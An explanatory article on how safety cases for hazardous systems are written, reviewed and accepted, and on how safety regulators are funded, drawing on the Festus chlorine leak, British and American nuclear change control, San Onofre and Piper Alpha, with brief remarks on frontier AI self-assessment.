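# Regulated self-assessment of safety cases and the funding of safety regulators

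## Safety cases and the ways of checking them

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a hazardous system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's operator usually writes it before a major decision, such as starting a reactor or opening a railway line. Nuclear power, offshore oil, railways and armed forces all use safety cases, and since about 2024 researchers and companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two questions come up wherever people use safety cases. The first is who should certify that a case is good enough, which could be the operator under a regulator's supervision, the regulator itself, or an accredited outside body. The second is who should pay the regulator, which needs money and skilled staff to judge a case and enough independence to reject one.

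### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, divided a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever the operator can produce to support the claim, such as test results, design calculations or operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that a stack of relevant documents or a checklist of good practices is not a safety case without an explanation of why its contents show that the system is safe. They also put the burden of proof on the writer, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

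A small chlorine plant near Festus, Missouri, is a useful example because its protections failed in 2002 and investigators worked out why. The plant, owned by DPC Enterprises, moved chlorine from railway tank cars through a hose into smaller containers. Chlorine gas kills within minutes at 1,000 parts per million. The safety case below is invented, but it covers equipment the plant really had.

The top claim is that moving chlorine out of the tank car will not release enough gas to endanger workers or neighbours, either in normal work or after a foreseeable fault. Three sub-claims hold it up:

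- **The hose will hold.** Moist chlorine corrodes stainless steel, but a hose braided with Hastelloy C-276, a resistant alloy, withstands it. The evidence is the shipping papers and the tag on the hose, both of which name Hastelloy.
- **If the hose bursts anyway, emergency valves will stop the flow within a minute.** Chlorine sensors trigger the valves, and a worker can also press a button. The evidence is a log of daily tests of the shutdown system.
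- **The gas that escapes in that minute will not reach people at a dangerous concentration.** The evidence is a calculation of how the gas would spread, together with records of evacuation drills.

Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish deterministic arguments, which apply fixed rules to reach a yes or a no, from probabilistic and qualitative ones. The argument about the valves is probabilistic. Suppose the operator needs them to fail in no more than one emergency out of 100, and they pass a test every day for a year. If the tests are independent and the chance of failure, p, stays the same, the chance of 365 successes in a row is (1 − p)^365, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.8 per cent. Under these assumptions, the operator could say with 95 per cent confidence that the valves meet the target.

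This argument fails because, as investigators at the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found, the workers triggered the system every day but nobody required them to check whether the valves had fully closed. The log would therefore contain 365 triggers and no observed closures, which gives no data for the calculation. The third sub-claim also fails, because it depended on the leak lasting a minute. When the hose burst on 14 August 2002, four of the five valves failed to close completely. About 48,000 pounds (22 tonnes) of chlorine escaped over roughly three hours, and 63 people from the surrounding community sought medical checks.

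The evidence about the hose was false, whereas every entry in such a log could be true. The braiding was stainless steel, which looks exactly like Hastelloy, and the hose lasted 59 days. A quick X-ray test could have distinguished the two metals, but neither DPC nor its supplier used one.

Bishop and Bloomfield recommend supporting an important claim with two independent arguments, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the claim. The chlorine case has two arguments: the gas stays in if the hose holds, and it stops flowing if the valves close. They were not independent, because corrosion weakened the hose and CSB investigators traced the valves' failure to corrosion as well. Multiplying the two failure rates together would therefore have given a reassuring but nearly meaningless estimate of the risk.

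Corrosion also takes time, so a safety case that was sound when it was signed can later become unsound. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that safety engineers build a case from the start of design and maintain it until the system retires. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) likewise expects operators to update a case as the plant changes and to review all of it at least every ten years unless they can justify a longer gap, according to *Safety cases*, its 2026 guide for inspectors.

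### Four ways of deciding whether a case is good enough

Buhl and colleagues describe three steps: writing a safety case, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. The four common arrangements differ mainly in who reviews the case and who makes the decision.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who checks | Who decides | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised self-declaration | Operator | Operator, if anyone | Operator | Operator |
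| Regulated self-assessment | Operator | Operator, by procedures the regulator has approved; the regulator inspects | Operator, unless the regulator overrides it | Operator |
| Third-party certification | Operator | Accredited body | Accredited body, by granting or refusing a certificate | Operator, and sometimes the certifier for careless work |
| Acceptance by the regulator | Operator | Regulator | Regulator | Operator |

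The operator always writes the case because it knows the plant best and has to run it according to what the case contains. Liability also shifts surprisingly little. ONR explains that under British nuclear law the operator keeps the duty to produce an adequate case, whichever employee holds the title of safety case owner. An outside signature does not normally remove that duty. Courts may hold a certifier liable for a careless certificate, though how far depends on the country and the contract. In many countries, suing a regulator over a bad decision is harder still.

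Under unsupervised self-declaration, a manager at the chlorine plant signs the case and the transfer begins. Outsiders may not read it unless something goes wrong and courts and insurers get involved. The prospect of paying damages gives the operator a reason to be careful, but a weak one if a bad accident would cost more than the company owns.

Regulated self-assessment can look much like self-declaration from inside the plant, since the company's own people still write, review and certify the safety case. But a regulator has approved the procedures they follow and can enter the plant, read the case and stop the transfer. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* notes that most conditions in a British nuclear licence set goals and leave the arrangements to the operator. How much the two systems differ in practice depends on how often inspectors come, what they look at, and whether they have ever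 stopped an operator.

Under third-party certification, a specialist firm or institute decides whether the safety case is acceptable. The operator commonly chooses and pays this certifier. If the certifier is accredited, another body has checked its competence. Someone therefore has to oversee the certifier, and a government that hoped to avoid building its own expertise may still need a fair amount of it.

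Acceptance is the strictest arrangement on paper, because operation may not begin or continue until the regulator has formally agreed to the case. Britain adopted it for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, and Buhl and colleagues list nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways among the industries where a regulator must approve a case before it grants a licence. Acceptance causes delay, because each case has to wait for the regulator's experts. A regulator that has approved a plant may also be slow to find fault with it afterwards.

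Real regimes mix these arrangements. ONR, for instance, may itself assess an operator's ten-yearly review where it thinks that appropriate, so it does not have to examine every review equally closely.

### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

A reviewer can check a safety case for compliance, meaning whether the operator does what its own safety documents require, or for adequacy, meaning whether doing all of that would make the system safe enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for AI companies, but it also applies to chlorine plants. At Festus, a compliance reviewer who found an entry in the test log for every day would pass the plant, while an adequacy reviewer would ask what evidence there is that the valves close.

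Compliance reviews are still useful. Homewood and colleagues argue that companies follow their own rules better when they expect a review, and that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. They suggest using one of the Big Four accounting firms for the most basic compliance review and bringing in domain experts for the most thorough one. An adequacy review always needs such experts, because the reviewer must understand the hazard well enough to notice what the operator missed.

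Checkers drift towards checking compliance because it is easier to measure. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft and its 14 crew, listed auditing process instead of substance as a common failing of safety cases. A regulator makes the same mistake if it accepts a case after confirming only that every required chapter is present. A well-staffed inspectorate that supervises self-assessment may protect the public better than this kind of compliance review.

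The distinction matters a great deal for AI, where most companies started with safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for testing models and limiting their dangers. Buhl and colleagues argue that, to make a safety case, a developer must show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within its limits poses no unacceptable risk.

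### Who pays the regulator, and independence from whom

Adequacy reviews are expensive. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software of the computerised protection system at Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it did, and that the resulting delay cost many millions of dollars in lost income. Not every review is this large, but a regulator needs specialists if it is to question the arguments in a safety case as well as check that the documents are there. ONR describes assessing operators' submissions as a major component of its work.

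A regulator's money can come from the regulated industry, general taxation, or both. Charging the industry for the cost of regulating it is called cost recovery, and it takes two main forms. An hourly charge bills one operator for the time the regulator spends on it. The chlorine plant, for example, would pay for the days an inspector spent on its valves. A levy divides shared costs, such as training and research, among all operators by a formula, perhaps based on how much chlorine each one handles. Tax money reaches the regulator through an appropriation, which is a legislature's grant of authority to spend. Some regulators need an appropriation even to spend the fees they collect, so a regulator funded entirely by industry can still depend on the legislature for its budget.

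A safety regulator needs to be independent of both industry and government. Independence from industry lets it reject a case without fearing for its income or its officials' next jobs. Independence from government means that ministers cannot dictate a decision on a particular plant, or cut the regulator's budget because they disliked an earlier decision. Funding a regulator through fees can free it from ministers but make it dependent on companies, and funding it through taxes can do the reverse, but these effects depend on the details. An operator has little influence over a regulator if the law fixes the fee and the operator cannot withhold it. Where the state owns the operator, as it often does in nuclear power, pressure from industry and government may come from the same office.

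Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator habitually serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. It need not involve bribery, or even bad faith. Officials who get most of their information from companies, and who trained alongside the companies' engineers, can come to see a risk as the companies see it. Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether safety cases make capture more or less likely. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the drafting of general rules than the review of one case. But reviewing a case takes judgement, which leaves room for favours, and a regulator that never has to specify safe practice itself may build up less expertise. Giving way to a minister is a different problem from capture, though the effect on people living near the plant may be the same.

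Both questions are now pressing for frontier AI because developers largely judge the safety of their own models, and laws in California and the European Union have only begun to set duties around that judgement. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a safety review at each stage from training to release. An internal advisory group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under this system, but the standards and the decision were its own. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and that it was still working towards full safety cases. The same month, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements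 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). If legislators agree, somebody outside the companies will have to judge whether the safety arguments hold, and most of the people able to do that currently work for the companies.

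## Self-certification under supervision: the case for it and how nuclear licensing does it

Companies employ most of the people who understand hazardous plants, as they did in coal mining and nuclear power long before concerns about AI. Regulated self-assessment, in which the operator certifies its own safety case under a regulator's supervision, is based on this fact. Nuclear power is an unusually detailed example because British and American regulators have both written down which decisions a reactor's operator may make alone.

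### The case for trusting the operator

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), counted nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. The committee complained that there was too much law, and thought that so many rules encouraged people to treat safety as the inspectors' job. It wanted the main responsibility to rest with the people who create the risks and the people who work with them. Parliament followed much of this advice in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which put general duties on employers and gave inspectors the power to stop dangerous work.

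The strongest argument for self-certification under supervision is that the operator knows the plant better than the regulator does. An engineer who has run a plant for ten years knows which valve sticks in winter and which alarm the night shift ignores, whereas an inspector who visits for a few days has to find out by asking. A regulator's approval can also weaken the company's sense of responsibility, because a manager who has obtained a signature may feel that the matter is settled, and after an accident the company can point to the signature. Le Coze and Journé (2024), in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*, note that detailed rules expose the state to liability, because it has committed itself to an exact definition of safe practice.

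Self-certification also avoids delay. Suppose one site makes 400 changes a year and a specialist would need two weeks to check each one. Checking them all would take 800 specialist-weeks, or a year's work for about 17 people. Some of the delayed changes would be safety improvements.

The British government's fullest statement of the position is the *Regulatory Futures Review* (2017), which regulators carried out with the Cabinet Office. It proposed a general shift towards "regulated self-assurance", which covers both self-assessment by companies and checks by outside assurance bodies. The reviewers distinguished this from self-regulation because the regulator stays responsible for ensuring that companies obey the law, and they noted that nuclear power, drinking water and civil aviation, which are among the most heavily regulated industries, already rely on it. They expected the largest companies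 to assure themselves, most smaller ones to use an outside body, and those with bad records to stay under direct inspection. The reviewers estimated savings of about £120 million a year on budgets of £1.08 billion, based on the activities of five large regulators. This figure was a judgement about what might be possible, and they acknowledged that savings at any one regulator could be much larger or smaller.

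The same review warns about public trust. In 2015 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, consulted on letting hospitals report assessments of their own performance. People objected strongly because scandals at Mid Staffordshire and Morecambe Bay had recently shown that hospitals could fail to notice or admit their own problems, and the commission withdrew the plan. The review concluded that some sectors are ready for self-assurance sooner than others. It also observed that the public still blames the government when self-assurance goes wrong.

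Each of the arguments has a weak point. The operator may not know the plant best if somebody else wrote the safety case. Le Coze and Journé report that most French companies with hazardous sites subcontract theirs to consultants, and ONR's *LC 14*, an inspection guide, directs British nuclear inspectors to check how far a company relies on contractors and whether it can judge their work. An operator may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. Robens was running the Coal Board in 1966 when one of its waste tips slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Local people had complained about the tip for years. But Aberfan is also a problem for supporters of detailed regulation, because the mining laws of the time barely covered tips.

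The record since 1974 does not settle the argument. Employee deaths at work in Britain fell from 651 that year to fewer than 150 a year recently. But mines, shipyards and steelworks closed over the same decades, and the Act also brought scattered inspectorates together and strengthened their powers, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from giving employers more responsibility. Le Coze and Journé ask why newer and more flexible kinds of regulation failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis or the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion.

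### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, wanted regulation to use what a company knows and require the company to act on it. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) he proposed that each company write its own safety rules, suited to its equipment, and submit them to the regulator. After giving outside groups a chance to comment, the regulator would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. Approved rules would have the force of law, so a company could be prosecuted for breaking a rule it had written.

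An internal compliance group would do most of the inspecting. Braithwaite's most important addition was a duty on the head of that group to tell the regulator whenever management overruled it. If nobody reported an overruling, the head of compliance would personally have committed an offence. Government inspectors could then spend less time looking for faults in machinery and more time checking that the compliance group was doing its job.

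A plant manager can normally ignore an internal safety engineer without consequence, because nobody outside the company hears about the disagreement. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the manager has to expect a call from the regulator, and the engineer can speak up without seeming disloyal because the law requires it.

Braithwaite acknowledged three problems with the scheme. A regulator would have to read and approve a separate rulebook for every company, which might take more expertise than enforcing one rulebook for all of them. Companies would try to write rules that were easy to satisfy. And no law can make employees fully independent of the people who decide on their promotions. The scheme therefore works best where there are few operators, each large enough to support a serious compliance group, and the regulator has the staff to read what they send. Civil nuclear power comes close to meeting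 these conditions.

### How a British nuclear site changes its own plant

Every British nuclear site licence carries 36 standard conditions, all printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Most require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for some task. ONR may select any part of those arrangements for approval, and the company may not then alter an approved part without ONR's permission. These requirements cover the production and assessment of safety cases under Condition 14 and modifications under Condition 22, including repairs, new procedures and changes to the safety case itself.

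An operator might want to replace the two emergency pumps that feed water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply fails. The new pumps are more reliable, but they have digital controllers and take slightly longer to reach full flow. Before detailed design begins, the operator must classify the change by its safety significance. ONR's *LC22*, another inspection guide, describes four typical categories.

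| Category | What the change could do if people designed or carried it out badly | ONR's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | Cause a significant off-site hazard, for example a dose above 5 millisieverts, or undermine the main safety arguments | Usually approves it beforehand |
| 2/B | Cause a significant hazard on the site but little outside it | Receives information under agreed procedures |
| 3/C | Cause a minor hazard inside a building | Normally none |
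| 4/D | Cause no radiological hazard beyond the immediate work area | Normally none |

Five millisieverts is nearly twice the average person's yearly dose in Britain from all sources. The company has to judge the category by the unmitigated consequence, which means assuming that no safety system reduces the harm. At the Festus chlorine plant, this would have meant classifying a new hose by how much gas could escape if the emergency valves stayed open. For the reactor, it means assuming that the new pumps fail and nothing replaces them. The fuel could then overheat, so the change belongs in category 1/A even if the engineers are sure that the new pumps are better.

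The company then writes a safety case for the change, and colleagues check its assumptions and methods. For a high-category change, ONR also expects an independent nuclear safety assessment by people outside both the group that wrote the case and the group that operates the plant. These internal assessors are the nearest British equivalent to Braithwaite's compliance group. The industry's handbook for this work is the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), which first appeared in 2014.

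Next the case goes to the nuclear safety committee, which condition 13 requires every licensee to have. The committee needs at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the company's operations, and it cannot meet unless five members and an independent one are present. ONR sees each member's qualifications and can have a member removed. ONR must also receive a full record of what the committee discussed and advised within 14 days of every meeting.

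The committee only advises, so management can reject its recommendations. But condition 13 then requires the company to notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This is very close to Braithwaite's duty to report being overruled. It is weaker, though, because Braithwaite put the duty on the head of compliance, whereas the British licence puts it on the company, whose managers did the overruling. The meeting records partly make up for this, because an inspector who has read the committee's advice can see whether the company followed it.

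ONR normally receives the case for the pumps only after the committee has finished. According to ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), inspectors typically allow about three months to reach a decision. They avoid commenting formally on drafts, partly to protect their independence and partly because a company that expects ONR to find its mistakes may check its own work less carefully. ONR can also take a case "for information only", and the company then goes ahead under its own procedures.

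ONR controls the more important changes through hold points, which are stages that the company may not pass without permission. Some hold points use powers in the licence, and ignoring one of these is a criminal offence. Others use powers that the company has granted ONR in its own procedures. These have no statutory basis, but they save time on both sides, and ONR can switch to its legal powers if a company does not cooperate. Licence condition 22 lets ONR halt any modification, and condition 31 lets it shut down any plant or process on the site. In both cases the company needs ONR's consent to start again.

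The company assigns each change to a category, and this is the step where the system is easiest to abuse. An operator in a hurry could put a change in too low a category, or divide a large project into several small ones that each look harmless. ONR warns its inspectors about both and tells them to sample low-category changes from time to time. Inspectors also check the register of modifications and count the jobs that are finished but not formally closed, since a growing number suggests that drawings, training and instructions no longer match the plant.

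A British operator still cannot build a reactor on its own authority. For new plants, ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists hold points at the first structural concrete, the arrival of fuel and the first nuclear chain reaction. Operators self-assess most of the thousands of smaller decisions that follow. The balance may shift again, as ministers are considering the recommendations that a Nuclear Regulatory Task Force made in November 2025.

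### The eight American criteria

The United States handles the same problem with a single rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Every reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and what would happen in a set of accidents. The operator may change the plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria (eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations).

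Engineers first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect anything that the safety analysis report describes. If it could not, they can skip the eight criteria. The change to the emergency pumps clearly could, so the engineers have to go through all eight. The figures for the pumps are invented.

| The operator needs approval if the change would... | The new emergency pumps |
|---|---|
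| 1. More than minimally increase how often an accident in the report occurs | No, provided the new controllers are no likelier to start the pumps by mistake |
| 2. More than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions | No. Each old pump failed to start once in 400 attempts, and each new one fails once in 500 |
| 3. More than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report | No. The slower start raises the calculated dose at the site boundary from 10 to 11 millisieverts |
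| 4. More than minimally increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the report | No. If one pump fails, the other still supplies enough water |
| 5. Make possible an accident of a different type from those in the report | No. The report already covers a loss of feedwater |
| 6. Make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report | Yes. Both controllers run the same software, so one fault could stop both pumps, and the report covers the loss of only one |
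| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | No. Pressure in the cooling circuit peaks higher but stays below the limit |
| 8. Depart from the report's method of analysis | No. The engineers used the same computer program as before |

One "yes" is enough, so the operator must apply for a licence amendment. It could instead fit the second pump with a different type of controller, so that no single software fault could stop both. Or it could argue that the shared fault is too unlikely to count, which NRC guidance allows in some cases if the operator has good evidence about the software. The answer to the sixth question therefore depends on the judgement of an engineer who works for the company that wants to avoid the delay.

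Deciding whether an increase is "minimal" also takes judgement, though the industry has agreed some numbers with the NRC. For the third criterion, a rise in dose is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current figure and the regulatory limit. With a limit of 250 millisieverts and a current figure of 10, the gap is 240 and the allowance is 24, so a rise of 1 is well within it. A lower ceiling also applies to some accidents. An NRC summary from 1986 describes an older test that was stricter on paper. Operators needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which could include even a tiny increase in risk. The revision in the Federal Register (1999) introduced the minimal-increase principle.

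If every answer is no, the operator goes ahead. Under NRC guidance (2001), it must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need approval, and send the agency a brief summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore not learn of a change until long after the equipment has gone into service, unless an inspector happens to pick it from the files.

The British and American methods can give different results for the same change. ONR's categories depend on how much harm a botched change could do. The American criteria mostly depend on how far the change departs from an analysis the NRC has already accepted. If an operator replaces a very dangerous component with one that is nearly identical on paper, a British company should put the change in a high category, while an American company may well find it can proceed without NRC approval.

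### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced large components in this way at its San Onofre nuclear plant. Each of the plant's two working reactors had two steam generators, in which radioactive water passes through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water on the outside. The tubes are a safety barrier, since a broken one lets radioactive water into the steam that drives the turbines. Edison ordered new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and installed them between 2009 and 2011. They had to fit the same space and do the same job, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the internal structure and tube supports were different. Edison sought amendments to some technical specifications but concluded under 50.59 that the replacement as a whole did not need one.

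On 31 January 2012, a tube leaked in one of Unit 3's new generators, which had run for about eleven months, and the operators shut the reactor down. The release was tiny and hurt nobody. Inspections then found wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two reactors, and eight tubes in Unit 3 failed pressure tests. Neither reactor ran again, and in June 2013 Edison announced that the plant would close permanently.

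An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that steam was moving through parts of the generators much faster than Mitsubishi's computer model had predicted. The fast, dry steam made tubes vibrate and rub against their neighbours, and the supports did too little to stop sideways movement. The second of the eight criteria in Edison's evaluation, on the likelihood of a malfunction, should in principle have revealed the problem, but the engineers answered it using a wrong calculation, so the evaluation could not detect it. Edison supposedly knew the plant best, but it had relied on Mitsubishi for the design, and in 2013 the NRC cited it for failing to verify that design.

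The rule itself may have done some harm. Mitsubishi's root-cause report says designers considered changes that would have reduced the amount of dry steam, but rejected them because each had drawbacks. One drawback was that a change might have made it harder to justify the new generators under 50.59. If an operator can avoid a long review by keeping a design close to the old one, engineers have a reason to keep it close even when a bigger change would be safer.

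A 2014 inquiry by the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside, found that NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's 50.59 work in 2009, before the leak, and missed an opportunity to notice its shortcomings. Agency officials also disagreed about whether Edison should have applied for an amendment. Since the regulator's own experts could not agree afterwards on what the criteria required, the answer is unlikely to have been obvious to an engineer at the company beforehand.

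Defenders of the rule reply that 50.59 determines who reviews a change, not whether the design is sound. Separate rules on design control, which Edison broke, apply whoever reviews the change. They add that an amendment would probably not have saved the plant, because NRC reviewers do not usually repeat a manufacturer's steam-flow calculations. Operators had replaced steam generators at dozens of other American reactors without anything similar happening. The plant's monitors also detected the leak early enough for a safe shutdown.

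The second reply is the most serious, because it means that a regulator's acceptance is worth little if its reviewers do not examine the right thing. But it is still a guess about what the reviewers would have done. NRC staff found the problem with the model once they had a reason to look, so the agency had access to the necessary expertise. The last reply is weaker than it sounds. Eight tubes had worn so thin that they failed a test of whether they could withstand an accident, and several might have broken together if a steam pipe had burst during those months.

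San Onofre also complicates the idea that an operator owns its risk. An operator that expects to pass most of the cost of a failure on to customers has less reason to check its supplier's calculations. Edison had strong financial reasons to get the generators right, but a 2014 settlement left customers to pay roughly $3.3 billion of the $4.7 billion cost of the shutdown. A later settlement reduced the customers' share.

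American policy is moving towards fewer reviews of changes. In 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its licensing rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine reports that the revision would update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis and cover design changes during construction, whether the agency or the company asks for them. According to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, companies could also begin building parts with no safety significance before they have a permit, which again depends on someone classifying the parts correctly.

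### When cheating pays

Edison made a mistake, and nobody has shown that it cheated. But a system of self-assessment also has to cope with operators who know that their safety case is false. Economists usually approach this as a bet, following Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be what the company gains by cheating, *a* the probability that the regulator audits the case, *d* the probability that an audit finds the cheating, and F the penalty. Cheating does not pay only if

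*a* × *d* × F > G.

Suppose a company would save £5 million by skipping tests and inventing the results. The regulator audits one case in ten, and an audit has an even chance of discovering the fraud. The company's chance of getting caught is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, so the penalty must exceed £5 million ÷ 0.05, or £100 million, for the fraud to lose money on average. With a fine of £20 million, the company would pay an average of £1 million in penalties and still gain £4 million.

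The regulator can change any of the terms. If it audits half of all cases, the necessary penalty falls to £20 million. If it keeps auditing one in ten but trains its inspectors to detect 90 per cent of frauds, the penalty falls to about £56 million. Adding a second way of getting caught is cheaper than either. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that an employee tells the regulator, the chance of escaping both is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. The chance of getting caught therefore rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent, and the necessary penalty falls to about £34 million. This is a good argument for Braithwaite's duty to report, even if the duty does not improve the company's culture.

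Real cases suggest that the numbers are plausible. Southern Water, an English company that monitored and reported its own sewage discharges, pleaded guilty to thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015. In 2021 a judge found that it had acted deliberately and fined it £90 million. The company's own reports had left out evidence of the discharges, and the investigation began after tests found contaminated shellfish off the Kent coast. A false safety case for a rare accident is harder to discover, because there may be no physical evidence until the accident happens.

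Large fines also have limits. A company worth £60 million cannot pay £100 million, and if each audit has an even chance of detecting a violation, the regulator would have to audit at least one case in six to deter it. Courts may be reluctant to impose a fine that would bankrupt a local employer. Managers may expect to leave before anyone finds out, so a penalty on the company barely affects them, which is why Braithwaite wanted to give some duties to named people.

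Nuclear regulators have an advantage here because stopping a reactor costs its owner a great deal. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at £50 per megawatt-hour earns £1.2 million a day, so an 84-day shutdown would cost more than £100 million in sales. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the engineer George Galatis reported in the 1990s that the operator had been moving more hot fuel into a storage pool than its safety analysis allowed. The NRC eventually fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the long shutdown was the heavier penalty. Two of the plant's three reactors stayed closed for over two years, and the third never reopened. A regulator should not shut a plant simply to punish its owner, but it can refuse to allow a restart until it trusts the operator's safety case again, and operators know how expensive that delay would be.

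Deterrence has no effect on an honest mistake, since nobody at the company knows there is anything to hide. At San Onofre, a larger fine would have helped only if it had led Edison to check Mitsubishi's model more thoroughly. Somebody has to redo the calculations to catch errors like that one.

### What makes it supervision

Without certain powers and duties, regulated self-assessment becomes self-declaration with occasional visits. The regulator must approve the procedure for sorting changes into categories, and the company must not be able to alter it alone, because the sorting determines which changes the regulator sees. British inspectors can also call in a change from any category, however minor the company says it is. If a company knew that certain categories were never checked, it would have a strong incentive to put awkward changes there.

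The regulator also needs a complete and current register of changes. A summary every two years is too infrequent for equipment that can wear out in eleven months, as the tubes at San Onofre did. An up-to-date register costs little, since a well-run company needs one anyway, and it lets inspectors review a random selection of changes as well as the ones that look suspicious.

A company's internal reviewers of a safety case must not report to anyone who wrote it or needs it finished. They should have a personal duty to tell the regulator when management overrules them, and legal protection for doing so. The British rule on rejected committee advice is a good start, but it would be stronger if the independent members had to send the notice themselves. The same protection matters even more where employees do the regulator's own certification work, as in American aviation.

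The regulator must be able to stop operations immediately, without going to court first, and the operator should need the regulator's consent to restart. Penalties must be large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition at the audit rate the regulator can afford, which in nuclear power depends partly on the fees it charges operators. A regulator that halves its inspections should double its penalties, but few legislatures have passed laws that allow this.

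Finally, some of the inspectors must be able to follow the argument in a safety case and repeat its most important calculation. They need not do this for every case, and the operator should not know which ones they will choose. The NRC used its right to examine Edison's evaluation in 2009, so its inspectors had the documents more than two years before the tube leaked.

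## Acceptance by the regulator before operation

An inspector who samples a company's files may find a wrong calculation only after the equipment has started running. Under acceptance, the regulator checks the safety case before operation begins. Britain and Australia regulate offshore oil and gas this way. Norway drills in the same sea as Britain but relies mainly on each company's own controls, so comparing the three countries should give some idea of what acceptance adds.

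### The case for deciding first

An operator that certifies its own safety case also decides how much risk other people will bear. The people living near a chlorine plant did not choose its hose, and nobody asked them whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly leak each year was low enough. They also do not share the money the operator saves by accepting a little more risk. A regulator that answers to an elected legislature can review the safety case on their behalf, and its decision is probably the closest they will get to giving consent. This argument is weaker for an oil platform, where almost everyone in danger has taken a job there, although workers can only consent to risks they know about.

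The other argument for acceptance before operation is that a refusal can prevent harm, whereas damages and fines usually come after it. Problems can also be much easier to fix early. An engineer can move the living quarters away from the gas equipment on a drawing in a few days, but moving them on a finished platform may be impossible.

Neither argument requires the regulator to know the plant better than the operator. Suppose a company's own reviewers find 80 per cent of the serious flaws in its safety cases, and the regulator's experts find 30 per cent of those that remain. The share that nobody finds falls from 20 to 14 per cent. But if the company's reviewers relax, as ONR fears, and find fewer than about 71 per cent of the flaws, more will be missed than if the regulator had not reviewed the cases. Much of the disagreement about acceptance is about whether it makes operators more or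 less careful.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 190 kilometres north-east of Aberdeen, run by the American company Occidental. On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump that handled condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, stopped working. The night shift started a second pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate. Condensate escaped and exploded. The surrounding walls could hold back a fire but not a blast. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire. About 20 minutes later, a high-pressure gas pipeline burst. Many of the men who died had gathered in the living quarters to wait for helicopters that could not land. The disaster killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

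The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, found that Occidental's permit-to-work system, the paperwork meant to stop anyone starting a machine under repair, had broken down. A consultant had also warned managers that a long gas fire could destroy the platform's structure within minutes, but they thought such a fire too unlikely to plan for. A government inspector visited in June 1988 and noticed no serious problem. Piper Alpha did have some advance approval, because British law already required platforms to hold a certificate of fitness, but no outsider had to examine how the company would control a large fire and get people off.

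Cullen blamed the regulator as well as the company. Energy Voice reports that the Department of Energy had overseen both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest. Cullen's criticism of Occidental and the department's inspectors quickly led trade unions and the Labour Party to demand the company's prosecution (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990), though none followed. His report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted immediately (Barrell, 1992). The most important was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, for acceptance. Cullen thought that a safety case should first convince the company itself, and that showing it to a regulator met a legitimate expectation of workers and the public.

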